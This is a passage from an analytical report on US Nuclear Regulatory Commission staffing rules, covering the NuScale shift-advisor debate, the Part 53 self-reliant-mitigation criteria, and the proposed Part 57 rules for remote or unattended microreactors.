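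The advisor's location had no measurable effect on performance, and NRC staff gave the finding of groupthink little weight because the groupthink had done no harm. Bley called the lack of harm luck and compared it with the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers took earlier partial damage to a seal as a sign that they still had a safety margin. Kaarstad and colleagues argue instead that each episode of groupthink was brief and affected one of several events in a scenario, so it would barely show in an overall score.

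The experiment had only five crews, so it could easily have missed a real effect on performance. It also tested where to place an advisor rather than whether to have one, so it cannot show how much safety a plant loses by removing the post. It does give a reason to doubt that somebody working inside the crew can do the same job. That doubt applies equally to the merged post that the Commission has preferred since 1985.

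### Displays in a case nobody foresaw

A symptom-based procedure can deal with a cause that its writers never imagined, provided the effects show up in something the system monitors. This is an advantage over a procedure that begins with a diagnosis. A symptom-based procedure helps less if the instruments mislead the crew or the best action is not in the procedures. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) re-analysed two realistic Halden scenarios in which several complications meant that crews had to go beyond the procedures to get the best result.

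Bley's real example is a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in 2010. The electrical fault was practically impossible to diagnose in the first seconds, many components failed, and seven existing conditions complicated the event. The operators did not recognise that the reactor was cooling too fast. They blamed their simulator training, in which events that started similarly had usually developed differently. The training department had also taught them the wrong effect of resetting a relay. A better display might have drawn their attention to the cooling, but it would not have corrected their misunderstanding of the relay.

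The 2010 fire is weaker evidence of the advisor's value than it seems, because US plants were already supposed to have an advisor on shift. Bley concedes that event reports cannot prove that an independent observer would have made an event end well.

NuScale has a stronger argument than its displays: operators can shut down a module they do not understand and leave it to cool passively. The module then reaches a safe fallback state, which it holds if nobody acts. Bley supported removing the advisor from NuScale plants largely because operators are trained to do this and concentrate on the other modules. The agreement was explicitly limited to NuScale's design and practices. The argument still holds when operators cannot diagnose the problem, but it depends on passive cooling working in unforeseen cases, and the unresolved steam generator problem concerned that cooling.

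I find the staff's point about having time to call for help less convincing. The estimates of available time come from analysed events, so they may not hold for other events. A crew also has to realise that it needs help before it will call. More time to ask for advice would have helped the crew at Three Mile Island only if they had doubted their own reading of the instruments.

### Advice that the staff did not take up

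The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as a whole also accepted the smaller crew without an advisor. But its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) calls the change a "major departure" from decades of practice and says it could set a strong precedent. The committee recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the crew during the first start-up and the rise to full power, until operators had experience running several modules. It also warned that operators might become over-confident in the computer interface, and wanted drills to cover partial, confusing failures of the interface as well as complete ones.

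The staff replied the next month. In *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter*, Taylor (2021) agreed with the committee's first two numbered conclusions and acknowledged the third, which concerned reviews of future applications. Taylor did not respond to the advice on start-up and over-confidence, which was in the body of the committee's letter. NuScale's approval does not require a company that builds a plant to adopt either precaution, though the committee can raise both again when a company applies to build one.

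### The degree returns in 2026

The question of precedent soon came up in the drafting of Part 53. In a February 2022 letter, the committee advised the NRC staff to make each applicant justify having no advisor rather than eliminate the post for everyone. It was particularly concerned about the many first-of-a-kind designs that might use the new rules. The staff replied that they would require engineering expertise, and described this as consistent with the NuScale approval.

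The requirement is now section 53.730(f)(1), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. A company must explain how engineering expertise will be available to the operators in all plant conditions, in case they meet a situation that their procedures and training do not cover. The expert must know the plant and have either a Professional Engineer's licence or a bachelor's degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science. Guidance from the NRC fills in the details, and the resulting job differs from both the old advisor's and the one NuScale gave its second senior operator:

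| | Separate shift technical advisor | NuScale's second senior operator | Part 53 engineering expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical degree or engineer's licence | Required | Not required | Required |
| Works the controls | No | Yes | Only if also serving as an operator |
| Location | On site | On site | On site or elsewhere |
| Main role in an emergency | Observes and advises | Operates and advises | Advises when the crew asks |

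An off-site expert needs the same displays as the crew or similar data, and two means of communication that a single event is unlikely to disable together. The company also has to validate that the arrangement works. NuScale's approved plan has no comparable requirements for the engineers its operators might call.

Neither the 2021 nor the 2026 decision requires anyone with a degree to be on site, but they differ on whether operator training can replace a degree. In 2021 the staff thought it could, at least for NuScale. According to the 2026 guidance, the understanding needed in a novel incident comes from "an academic degree program in a technical discipline". A plant licensed under Part 53 must therefore have a qualified engineer available, even if its design requires less of operators than NuScale's does.

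The new rule deals better with missing knowledge than with a crew that is confidently wrong. The staff accept a response time of up to ten minutes, but an off-site expert only has to answer the request in that time, not understand the problem. The expert has to keep up with the state of the plant, for instance by following shift handovers, but need not watch continuously. The Halden experiment suggests that an engineer watching live data from another building might well be more independent than a senior operator at the next desk. But the rule does not require such monitoring, and a company may instead give the job to a senior operator on the same shift who has a degree.

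One engineer may also cover several plants of the same or similar design if the company shows that the workload is manageable. This is difficult to show for events such as a regional grid failure, when several crews might need the same engineer at once.

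## Part 53: reactors whose safety does not depend on operators

NuScale won approval for a crew of three by arguing from the details of its own reactor, so a company with a different design would have had to make its own case. Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, writes the core of NuScale's argument into the regulations. A plant whose design meets five criteria belongs to a class with lighter operator requirements, and its owner needs no exemption. The rule is optional, so companies can still license reactors under the older rules, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

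Plants in this class are called self-reliant-mitigation facilities. eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the online edition of the regulations, classifies all other Part 53 plants as interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities. The owner of an interaction-dependent plant must use human factors analyses to justify the proposed numbers and positions of operators, much as NuScale did. The owner of a self-reliant plant has to show less about its crew, only that there will be enough operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and that somebody will be responsible for the plant at all times.

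The NRC determines each plant's class when it approves the plant's operating licence, or the combined licence to build and run it, rather than when it approves a standard design.

To qualify, a plant must not rely on its operators for safety, however automated it is. The NRC (2026) gave this answer in its replies to public comments, after Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, complained that the draft rule was fixated on operators and ignored the automation of future reactors. A reactor that people run by hand every day can therefore qualify if it shuts down and cools itself without their help, while one that runs itself for months can fail to qualify if even one accident would require somebody to open a valve.

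### What the design must do without people

The criteria are in section 53.800(a), reproduced in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). The rule does not list specific designs, so the examples here are hypothetical unless they mention NuScale.

Under (a)(1), the plant must meet the NRC's safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident. The limits include a radiation dose of 25 rem for design-basis accidents and a measure of the plant's overall risk. A small reactor would pass if its fuel coating contained the radioactive material even at the highest temperature the fuel could reach without cooling. A reactor would fail if it stayed under the dose limit only because an operator closed a ventilation damper within the hour.

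Criterion (a)(2) applies the same idea to the risk analysis. The usual tool is a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists sequences of failures and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each. The sequences range from events the owner expects during the plant's life to very unlikely ones, and the plant must meet the limits for all of them without human help. If a plant loses its pumps and outside power but air flowing naturally past the vessel still cools the core, that sequence counts in the design's favour. A design that copes with the standard accidents would still fail the criterion if somebody had to start a backup pump in a rare sequence where two valves stick.

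For (a)(3), the designers list the functions that keep the plant safe and assign each to people, automation, equipment or the physics of the design. None of these functions may depend on a credited human action. A design meets this requirement for shutdown and cooling if its control rods fall into the core when the power fails and its heat escapes through the vessel wall. It still fails (a)(3) if an operator must stop air from reaching hot graphite after a pipe breaks.

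### Human error and stuck equipment

Criterion (a)(4) requires the plant's response to every analysed event to rely only on safety features that credible human errors cannot disable and that would not credibly need manual operation when equipment fails. Without this criterion, a safety analysis could count on no operator action and still assume that operators do no harm.

The errors can be of commission, such as switching off a pump that should be running, or of omission, such as forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance. The crew at Three Mile Island made an error of commission when they cut back the emergency cooling. A plant whose safety depended on cooling that its operators could mistakenly turn off would fail (a)(4), even if the cooling started automatically and worked perfectly.

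A reactor in a concrete silo could give off its leftover heat to air rising through open ducts. The ducts would have no fans or doors, so nobody could switch the cooling off by mistake and no motor could fail. This design would have a good chance of passing, although its owner would also have to consider whether workers could block the ducts.

Suppose the owner adds dampers to the ducts to save heat during normal operation. An operator who forgets to open them can disable the cooling, so the design no longer meets the rule. The rule allows engineered protections against human failure, so the owner could fit springs that force the dampers open when the air gets hot. But if the springs can jam and somebody must then open the dampers with a crank, the design still does not meet the rule, because it needs manual operation after an equipment failure. To fix this, the owner could fit enough independent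 dampers that a few jams do not matter, or cut permanent openings that the dampers cannot cover.

Under (a)(4), the plant has to be safe even if a person does not take over when a machine fails, or takes over when they should not. A person may still be there, but a safety feature cannot depend on them as a backup, as automated systems for dangerous jobs commonly do.

Much depends on the word "credible", which the rule does not define. An operator leaving one damper shut is plainly credible, but two technicians independently bypassing two locks is a less clear case. The NRC will have to settle such questions in individual reviews.

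The status of software is also a little unclear. One commenter, Tom Gurdziel, proposed adding digital software and controls to the accepted ways of meeting (a)(4). The NRC refused because it wanted highly robust protection against human error, such as inherent features or protections engineered for the purpose. Yet it told another commenter, Romney Duffey, that applicants could meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. The two replies are compatible if software may perform a safety function but gets no special credit as protection against human error. An applicant would then have to show that a wrong setting or a bad update could not disable the software, and that nobody would have to step in if it crashed.

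### Defence in depth without a deadline

The last criterion, (a)(5), is that the plant must have adequate defence in depth without relying on any important human action. The NRC softened this text after a comment from Jesse Seymour, who read the draft as requiring every layer of protection to work without people and called that "excessive and likely impractical to achieve". The NRC agreed that adequate defence in depth does not require this, and said it did not want to discourage operators from contributing. A plant can therefore pass if its fuel coating, vessel and building give enough protection on their own, even if an operator can also add coolant.

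NuScale's first design might not have qualified under Part 53 as a reactor whose safety does not depend on operators, because it included two important human actions. The later design had none and would have had a better case. The NRC reviewed both under the older rules, so it never had to decide whether either qualified.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to limit how long a plant must manage without people. It suggested seven days in one comment and 72 hours in another, arguing that few plants would meet a requirement with no time limit. The NRC refused because a plant must reach a defined end state without any credited human action, however long that takes, and lasting an arbitrary number of hours would not show that it had. A reactor that gives off its heat to the air indefinitely would pass because it reaches a safe fallback state and stays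 there, while one that would overheat unless its cooling tank was refilled after 72 hours would fail.

The industry is right that three days is long enough to bring in help after most accidents. But a large earthquake or flood can damage the plant and block the roads at the same time, which may make a three-day deadline hard to meet. The NRC's stricter version also makes the class easier to understand, because "does not depend on operators" has no unstated time limit.

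### What people still have to do

A self-reliant plant still has operators, who must monitor its fuelled reactors continually. One of them must always be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. The draft rule required this only at self-reliant plants. After Seymour pointed this out, the NRC extended the requirement to interaction-dependent plants, whose operators are more likely to need it.

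The plant must also give operators the data they need to assess an emergency. They must be able to send out maintenance staff promptly and carry out their part of the emergency plan immediately. Operators have to notify the authorities, keep radioactive releases within limits and decide whether safety equipment is fit for use. As at any Part 53 plant, they must have access to engineering expertise. Only a licensed operator, or a trainee under an operator's direct supervision, may use the controls that directly change the reactor's power.

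Part 53 still requires a licensed supervisor with no other duties to be at the reactor while fuel is moved, unless the reactor can refuel while running.

The rule does not say that operators must otherwise be on site. According to the NRC, a self-reliant plant may or may not have staff there continuously, and the agency changed "plant personnel" to "personnel" in parts of the rule to avoid excluding people in remote locations. The criteria establish only that the plant can survive an accident without its operators. The staffing plan and the design of the controls determine whether operators can do their remaining duties from another building.

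The best reason to require a shutdown button and a continual watch at a plant that can do without them is that a person may notice something the safety analysis missed and shut the reactor down. An operator may also approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence conditions.

### Licensing the job instead of the person

The people who do this work are called generally licensed reactor operators. The regulation itself licenses anyone whose job may involve working the controls of a self-reliant plant and who follows the conditions, so operators don't apply to the NRC or receive a licensing letter from it. There is no separate grade of senior operator, because every generally licensed operator may direct the others.

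In an early draft, the NRC had instead proposed "certified operators" whom it would not license. When Keller proposed that the NRC accept companies' own certification of operators, the agency replied that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing them. The general licence complies with the Act but ends the NRC's examination of individual operators.

| | Individually licensed operator | Generally licensed operator |
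|---|---|---|
| Start of licence | NRC decides on an application | Automatic with a qualifying job |
| Medical examination | Before licensing, then every 2 years | Part 53 sets no requirement |
| First examination | NRC approves each examination in advance and reviews the graded papers | NRC approves the programme, and may attend |
| Repeat examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval set in the company's programme |
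| End of licence | After 6 years unless renewed, or on leaving the job | On leaving the job |

The NRC keeps some control. It approves the training and examination programmes before the company uses them, receives a list of the operators each year and can suspend an individual's licence. Operators with a general licence are subject to drug and alcohol testing and must report a felony conviction within 30 days. Anyone who fails a repeat examination must stop working as an operator until they retrain and pass.

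No one outside the company now judges each operator before they start. A company short of staff has a reason to pass a borderline candidate, and the NRC might learn of it only at an inspection. The company can also waive an examination if its approved programme allows this. New York's energy research authority objected to the new licence for reasons like these, and wanted these operators to have a licence and medical standards similar to those of other reactor operators. The NRC answered that these operators have no role in fulfilling the plant's safety functions, and that their minimal effect on safety warrants less oversight.

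The Nuclear Energy Institute doubted that the change reduced paperwork enough to be worthwhile. The NRC responded by listing the medical reviews, applications, renewals and advance approvals that companies would avoid, and cited its estimate of about $2 million in savings per plant. Shepherd Power, another commenter, argued that the simulator requirements were still excessive for people with no safety function, but the NRC kept them.

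The NRC's case is reasonable if it has classified the plant correctly, because examining operators individually costs money and adds little safety where their mistakes do no harm. But the plant and its operators are now less independent as protections. If the NRC wrongly concludes that a plant is self-reliant, the plant will depend on operators whose competence the NRC has done less to check. The same operators would also have to decide whether to depart from the licence in an emergency, which calls for judgement in a situation the rules did not anticipate. The NRC therefore has reason to look hard at the companies' training programmes, though this does not show that every operator needs a government examination.

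### Automatic refusal of a demand for power

Part 53 also lets software make a decision that people have traditionally made. In load following, a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals, for example when demand on the grid rises. Whoever sends the signal may know nothing about the state of the reactor, so Section 53.740(f), in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), permits load following only if a person or an automated system can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation or that the condition of the equipment rules out.

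Any one of three options is enough to do this: a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system that acts earlier than the settings in the main safety analysis require. The clause applies to both classes of plant.

Suppose a reactor is running at 80 percent power with one cooling fan out of service, and the grid operator's computer requests 100 percent. The control system has a limit of 85 percent while the fan is out, so it blocks the increase without human intervention. Normally, a licensed operator must monitor the plant whenever someone operates equipment that could indirectly change the reactor's power. That requirement does not apply during load following, though a self-reliant plant's staffing plan must still provide for continual monitoring.

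It makes sense to automate this decision because the limits are known in advance, a computer can check them faster than a person, and a refused increase leaves the reactor at a power it was already handling. But the clause does not require the system that refuses demands to be independent of the system that carries them out, so one software fault could cause a bad change in power and also prevent the refusal. The reactor's ordinary protection system would then have to stop the change.

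### Keeping the plant in the class

A plant that meets the five criteria when it is licensed may not meet them ten years later. Section 53.805(a)(6) requires the owner to ensure that the design continues to meet them for as long as the plant operates with fuel. NuScale's conditions of applicability, by contrast, had to hold when a plant owner wanted to use the staffing approval.

The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to delete the duty in (a)(6) because another section already governs changes to a plant. The NRC refused because that section determines whether a change needs a licence amendment, whereas (a)(6) concerns whether the whole design still belongs in the class. The difference could matter when changes accumulate. For example, an owner might raise the reactor's power slightly and later replace a fixed vent with one that workers can close. Together, the two changes might make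 an operator's action necessary.

The general licence covers only self-reliant plants, so an owner whose plant lost that status might have nobody with the right licence to run it. This gives owners a strong incentive to keep the plant within the criteria, but also an incentive to conclude that a doubtful change still meets them.

### Inherent safety before operating experience

The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposed rule, including some objections to the basis for the new class. Gurdziel argued that nobody has enough experience with advanced reactors to regulate them this way. He proposed that a small panel of experts handle each new type until it had run for five to seven years. The NRC agreed that first-of-a-kind applications would be hard to prepare and review, but said early discussions with applicants, followed by inspections during construction and operation, could largely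 deal with the problem.

Inspections during operation come late for this purpose, because the first plant of a new type can be classed as self-reliant when it is licensed, before anyone has run it. The NRC's advisory committee had suggested a compromise for NuScale, with extra engineering expertise on shift until the operators had experience. The criteria for self-reliant plants include no such trial period.

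Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, wanted the NRC to accept an inherent safety characteristic as the sole means of preventing or limiting an accident only if tests had shown it to be at least as reliable as engineered equipment. The NRC said it agreed with this limit but did not change the rule. It pointed to the existing requirement that applicants demonstrate each design feature through analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. Read literally, that requirement allows analysis alone, without the tests Lyman wanted.

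Lyman's condition seems right for a plant whose operator requirements will be lighter because of such a characteristic. The physics may be simple and well established, but its effect in a particular machine may not be. Natural circulation is a simple principle too, but NuScale's first design had its unresolved steam generator problem.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, instead wanted the NRC to drop the requirement that, for events other than design-basis accidents, the safety analysis not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or procedure. The NRC kept the requirement but confirmed that inherent characteristics can count towards defence in depth.

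### How far to trust the risk analysis

Duffey asked how much redundancy was enough, given that risk assessments are limited and their scenarios incomplete. The NRC replied that designs differ too much for a general answer and that it would judge each application separately. It also changed the rule to let applicants use other systematic methods of evaluating risk, but this does not address Duffey's concern about missing scenarios.

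One alternative is to assume the worst and show that the plant survives. The NRC accepts such bounding calculations as only part of the evidence, because very pessimistic assumptions can hide which risks matter most. It also expects its advisory committee to point out event sequences that applicants have overlooked.

The worry is serious for this class because nearly all of the five criteria refer to the same set of analysed events, so an event the analysts missed can escape several criteria at once. The best protection is a feature that works whatever started the accident. For example, a reactor that loses heat through its vessel wall does so after a pipe break, a fire or a software fault, unless the event has blocked the heat's path. An applicant with such a feature relies less on the list of events being complete than one whose plant has a separate automatic response to each event.

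It is unclear whether the NRC has yet approved any plant in the class. The rule took effect only in late April 2026, and the NRC decides whether a plant belongs to the class at the end of its licence review, so an approval in 2026 would have been quick. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, the next test is whether developers use the rule and whether it changes licensing in practice. Developers of very small reactors may prefer to wait for Part 57, a separate rule the NRC has proposed for such reactors.

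## Microreactors with nobody on site

NuScale's plant would have three licensed operators, and a self-reliant plant under Part 53 must have somebody watching its reactors at all times. Some developers of very small reactors, called microreactors, want to run them with nobody on site. Microreactors would produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and some would arrive in shipping containers. Likely customers include remote communities, military bases and disaster relief operations. A developer may want all three kinds of permission at once: to have fewer people, to put them in charge from elsewhere, and to use a reactor that can run without them.

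On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed rules for these reactors, 10 CFR Part 57. Most of what is known about the proposal comes from the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which contains the proposed text and the agency's reasons. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The rule was probably not final in late October, because on 28 October gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactors, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order. It is unclear whether the NRC met the deadline or what it changed, so the May text is the best guide to its intentions.

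### What a crew costs at a small plant

Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff need leave and training. Suppose each of them costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, so that a post costs $1 million a year. The 1983 rule requires four licensed people on shift for a single running reactor, which comes to $4 million. If the plant runs at full power 90 percent of the time, the crew adds this much to the cost of each megawatt-hour:

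| Electrical output | Four posts on site | One post on site | One post shared by ten reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | $0.51 | $0.13 | $0.01 |
| 50 megawatts | $10 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 5 megawatts | $101 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 1 megawatt | $507 | $127 | $13 |

The salaries and running time are assumptions, but changing them would not alter the fact that a crew of fixed size costs 200 times as much per unit of electricity at a 5-megawatt plant as at a 1,000-megawatt one. At an assumed price of $60 a megawatt-hour, four posts would cost the 5-megawatt plant more than its whole revenue, and one post would cost about 40 percent of it. A village that now burns diesel might pay several times the assumed price and could perhaps afford one post.

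If a company moved all its operators off site but had to keep two guards there around the clock, at the same cost per person, it would still spend $2 million a year on the guards. Security rules therefore affect the economics about as much as operator rules do.

### Which reactors could use Part 57

A reactor has to meet two numerical limits. The first, in section 57.25(a), caps the radiation dose to anyone outside the site at 1 rem over the whole course of an accident severe enough to cover a broad range of design-basis accidents. The average American receives about that much from all sources in a year and a half. Part 53 allows 25 rem for its design-basis accidents.

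A company could calculate the dose in either of two ways. It could use a maximum hypothetical accident, which assumes a severe release of radioactive material, however unlikely. Or it could use a maximum credible accident, which may leave out physically unrealistic assumptions, but it would then need more analysis to justify the smaller release. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries depending on the method.

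The hypothetical accident is the better evidence for a plant with nobody on site, because it depends less on the analysts having thought of every way an accident might start. Still, it doesn't assume that everything fails. As the NRC describes them, both methods assume damaged barriers and bad weather, but also a leak rate no higher than the maximum allowed and only a single failure of safety equipment.

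Dose also falls with distance so, as the NRC points out, even a large conventional reactor could meet a dose limit if its site were big enough. This is one reason for the second limit, in 57.25(b), which allows each reactor at most 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The agency compared a range of designs and found 71 to 154 tons in large water-cooled reactors at the start of a fuel cycle and about 43 in a large molten salt reactor. None of the others had more than 9.3. The limit thus seems to exclude only large reactors, and small modular reactors might qualify as well as microreactors.

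The fuel limit is meant to restrict both the radioactive material that could be released and the leftover heat after shutdown. It restricts heat only crudely, because leftover heat depends mainly on how much power the reactor has been producing. If two reactors each held 9 tons of fuel, but one ran at 10 megawatts of heat and the other at 200, the second would have about twenty times as much leftover heat. The NRC asked whether it should instead use a performance test, such as a limit on how fast the fuel would heat up if no heat escaped. That would be more informative for an unattended plant, because the rate of heating directly affects how long the plant can wait for help.

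Section 57.30 also requires the design to have six attributes: control of the chain reaction, removal of leftover heat, barriers that hold in radioactive material, shielding, control of routine releases, and security built into the design where possible. The first two do the most to replace an operator. Power must tend to fall when it rises too far, control devices must be able to shut the reactor down quickly, and cooling after an accident must be passive and highly reliable.

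### When a plant counts as operator-independent

Under section 57.391, a plant is operator-independent if its design shows that keeping the dose within 1 rem requires no operator action. All other Part 57 plants are operator-dependent, and their operators need individual NRC licences. Operator-independent plants would use generally licensed operators, as self-reliant plants do under Part 53.

Part 57's test is simpler than Part 53's five criteria. Its dose limit is much stricter, but it covers human actions less thoroughly. Part 53 requires safety features that credible human errors cannot disable. The Part 57 definition covers only actions that operators need to take and has no separate criterion for harmful actions, so a plant could apparently qualify even if a maintenance worker's mistake could push the dose above 1 rem.

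The NRC did consider such mistakes elsewhere in the proposal. If a credible operator or maintenance error could cause a dose above the limit, the design has to reflect state-of-the-art human factors engineering, which means suiting it to what people can reliably do. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) says that NRC staff also took these errors into account in the rules for drug and alcohol testing. These measures make errors less likely, but Part 53's approach of making them harmless is safer for a plant that workers visit only occasionally, because nobody may be there the next day to notice a valve left in the wrong position.

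Oversight of the operators would also be lighter. The NRC would approve a company's examination programme before its first use, but it would check the training programme through inspections rather than approve it.

Part 53 requires continual monitoring of a self-reliant plant's fuelled reactors. The proposed staffing sections of Part 57 contain no equivalent, which may be the biggest change from Part 53. As under Part 53, operators must be able to receive plant data and start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are, but that doesn't clearly require anybody to be watching at all times.

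The number of operators would depend on a staffing plan. The company has to support the plan with human factors analysis, and the NRC has to approve it. The plan must also cover maintenance, firefighting, radiation protection, engineering, security and emergency response. It becomes part of the operating licence, so the company would need a licence amendment to cut staff later. One NRC reviewer could use the plan to insist on a continuous watch, but another could accept less.

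### Remote operation, autonomous operation and an empty site

The proposal defines remote operation as control of the reactor from outside the site boundary. Under 57.60(a)(1)(iv), a company planning remote operation must describe and assess the equipment it will use, and demonstrate that the reactor can run safely and reach and hold a safe shutdown, including in abnormal conditions. A company that only monitors the reactor from outside must protect the accuracy of the safety data people need to act, and keep sensitive data from anyone who might use it in an attack.

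The clause on autonomous operation is weaker than the one on remote operation because it does not specify what the company's assessment has to demonstrate. It requires the company to describe and assess the features that let the plant operate and perform its safety functions "without reliance on human intervention, external command, or active control system input". This wording also fits passive features better than software. Rods that drop when the power fails need no active control input, but a program that adjusts the reactor's output all day does. A developer who wants software to run the reactor would find little in this clause about how reliable the software must be.

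The rules on accounting for nuclear material are the clearest sign that the NRC expects empty sites. Plants with fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235 that "do not have personnel on site" must take a physical inventory of that fuel at least every six months, instead of every twelve, because the NRC wants extra assurance that nobody has stolen or lost any. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, the agency would also rely on targeted inspections of these plants instead of keeping an inspector there permanently, so months could pass without a visit from company or government staff.

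A licensed supervisor must still usually be present when workers move fuel in the core, as under Part 53.

### What a university test can show

Purdue University in Indiana announced a test of remote, automatic power control in September 2026. Tests like this are useful because they use a real reactor, with real instruments and delays, rather than a simulator. But this one is seriously limited by its scale, because Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, produces only about 10 kilowatts of heat. Just after shutdown, a reactor still gives off roughly 6 percent of its full power. For PUR-1 that is about 600 watts, less than an electric kettle uses. For a plant that turns 15 megawatts of heat into 5 megawatts of electricity, it is about 900 kilowatts.

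A test at a university reactor can show that software changes the power correctly and that commands and data arrive in time, but not that a commercial microreactor will cool itself after a pipe breaks. It is also poor evidence that a reactor can run with nobody on site, because research reactors in the United States normally have a licensed operator at the controls who can take over. To support removing that operator, a test would have to include faults in the communications link, the sensors and the control software, and the people on site would have to refrain from intervening while the plant responded.

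Government demonstration reactors may provide more relevant evidence. Under proposed section 57.18(e), an applicant could rely on an authorisation from the Department of Energy or the Department of War for a reactor that has been tested and has functioned safely. The applicant would have to show how that authorisation addresses the NRC's rules.

### One operator for several reactors

The table of crew costs shows why developers would like to share operators. Power Magazine reports that Part 57 could allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet. The proposed text does not expressly allow this, but it sets no maximum number of reactors per operator, and a general licence is valid at "the facility or facilities at which the operator is employed". The staffing plan would have to justify the number of reactors per operator.

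Sharing an operator among reactors can work well when their faults are unrelated. Suppose an operator watches 20 reactors, each of which needs two hours of attention once every 500 hours on average. While the operator deals with one, the chance that at least one of the other 19 needs attention is 1 − e^(−19 × 2/500), or about 7 percent. A colleague on call could cover those cases.

The calculation fails when one cause affects many reactors. A storm could cut the outside power to all 20 at once, and a bad software update could disturb them all in the same way. Mass production makes the second case more likely. According to slides by Dickson and colleagues, the holder of a licence to manufacture reactors could make some design changes without prior NRC approval. That makes improvements easier, but a mistake could spread to every copy.

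A related dispute concerns sites with several reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which wants faster licensing of advanced reactors, objects that the proposal and its draft guidance would make companies consider accidents at more than one reactor even when the reactors are independent. It calls this unprecedented because the older siting rules require it only when reactors are so closely connected that an accident at one could affect the safety of another.

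The objection is reasonable for two sealed reactors that share only a site. It is much weaker if they share an operator, a data link and a control program, because those are connections too. NuScale had to test its crews on events that hit several modules at once, and a company with one operator for 20 sites should have to do the same. The test would show how long the operator takes to respond, although a slow response is tolerable if every reactor can stay within the dose limit without the operator.

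### Losing the link

A satellite connection that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours a remote operator cannot see the plant or shut it down, although the proposal requires operators to be able to do so immediately. The company has to show that the reactor can reach and maintain a safe shutdown in abnormal conditions, which presumably include a lost link. But the remote operation clause doesn't specify whether the reactor must shut down when the link fails, or how long it may keep running.

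The obvious response to a lost link is to shut the reactor down automatically, which puts it in a safe state and keeps it from running unwatched for long. But a remote town might depend on the reactor for heat, and would need that heat most during the kind of blizzard that could knock out the satellite dish. A company could reasonably let the reactor run at steady power for a short fixed period, refuse any increase, and then shut it down unless someone has arrived or the link has returned. A second link by a different route would make losing contact rarer, provided the same storm can't take out both.

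Part 53 already requires a backup link of this kind for an off-site engineering expert, and it would be odd to require less for the connection to the operator.

### Hackers and false commands

Remote control gives attackers a way in. Somebody who took over the operator's console could raise the reactor's power, block a shutdown, or show the operator normal readings during a malfunction. A remote operator would have only those readings to go on, whereas an operator on site might also hear an alarm or see that a pump had stopped.

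Every Part 57 plant would need a cybersecurity programme, but the reactor's physical design is a stronger defence. If power falls by itself as the fuel heats up, and heat escapes through the vessel wall, an attacker who controls every computer still cannot overheat the fuel. The analysis has to prove this for harmful commands as well as missing ones, because a reactor that is safe when left alone may not be safe if someone withdraws the control rods as fast as the motors allow. Designers can limit the speed and travel of the rods with hardware that no remote command can change.

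An attacker who gained access to a shared operations centre might also be able to shut down a whole fleet. That would probably cause no radiation dose, so it would not count as harm under the entry limit, but it could still harm a military base or a hospital by cutting off its power.

### Guards, locks and the time help takes

The proposal would not automatically require armed guards. Each company would assess its design against the NRC's design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must withstand. The company would have to assume that its staff could do nothing to limit the damage. If the dose from sabotage stayed within the 25 rem reference value used at other reactors, the plant would be exempt from Part 57's security requirements against sabotage. Separate rules against the theft of nuclear material would still apply.

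An attack could therefore cause a dose of 20 rem, twenty times the limit for accidents, without triggering those requirements. The assessment is much more convincing for an empty site because it assumes that operators can do nothing, but the higher dose limit makes it less convincing. The accident limit is based on the idea that no neighbour should need protecting from acute harm. If the NRC uses this idea to justify doing without an operator, it should explain why the dose from sabotage may exceed that limit.

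A plant that fails the assessment needs to detect intruders, work out what is happening, keep communications open and stop an attack in time. Police or other armed responders from off site could stop the attack, if the company gives them information about the plant and offers regular training. If the doors and walls hold attackers for 30 minutes after an alarm, and the nearest armed officers are 90 minutes away, the plan fails. The company could thicken the walls, bury the reactor or pay for guards, but guards would undo much of the saving from having nobody on site.

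Help for a fire or leak would also have to come from off site. A company must show that a fire in any part of the plant would not stop the safety equipment from working, and must coordinate its emergency plan with local responders. The operator must be able to send maintenance staff "promptly", but the provision does not define this in hours. There would be no emergency planning zone, the area around a conventional plant where authorities prepare measures such as evacuation. The NRC argues that these reactors could not cause the fast, widespread accidents that make such zones useful.

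### The states' objections and the case for the rule

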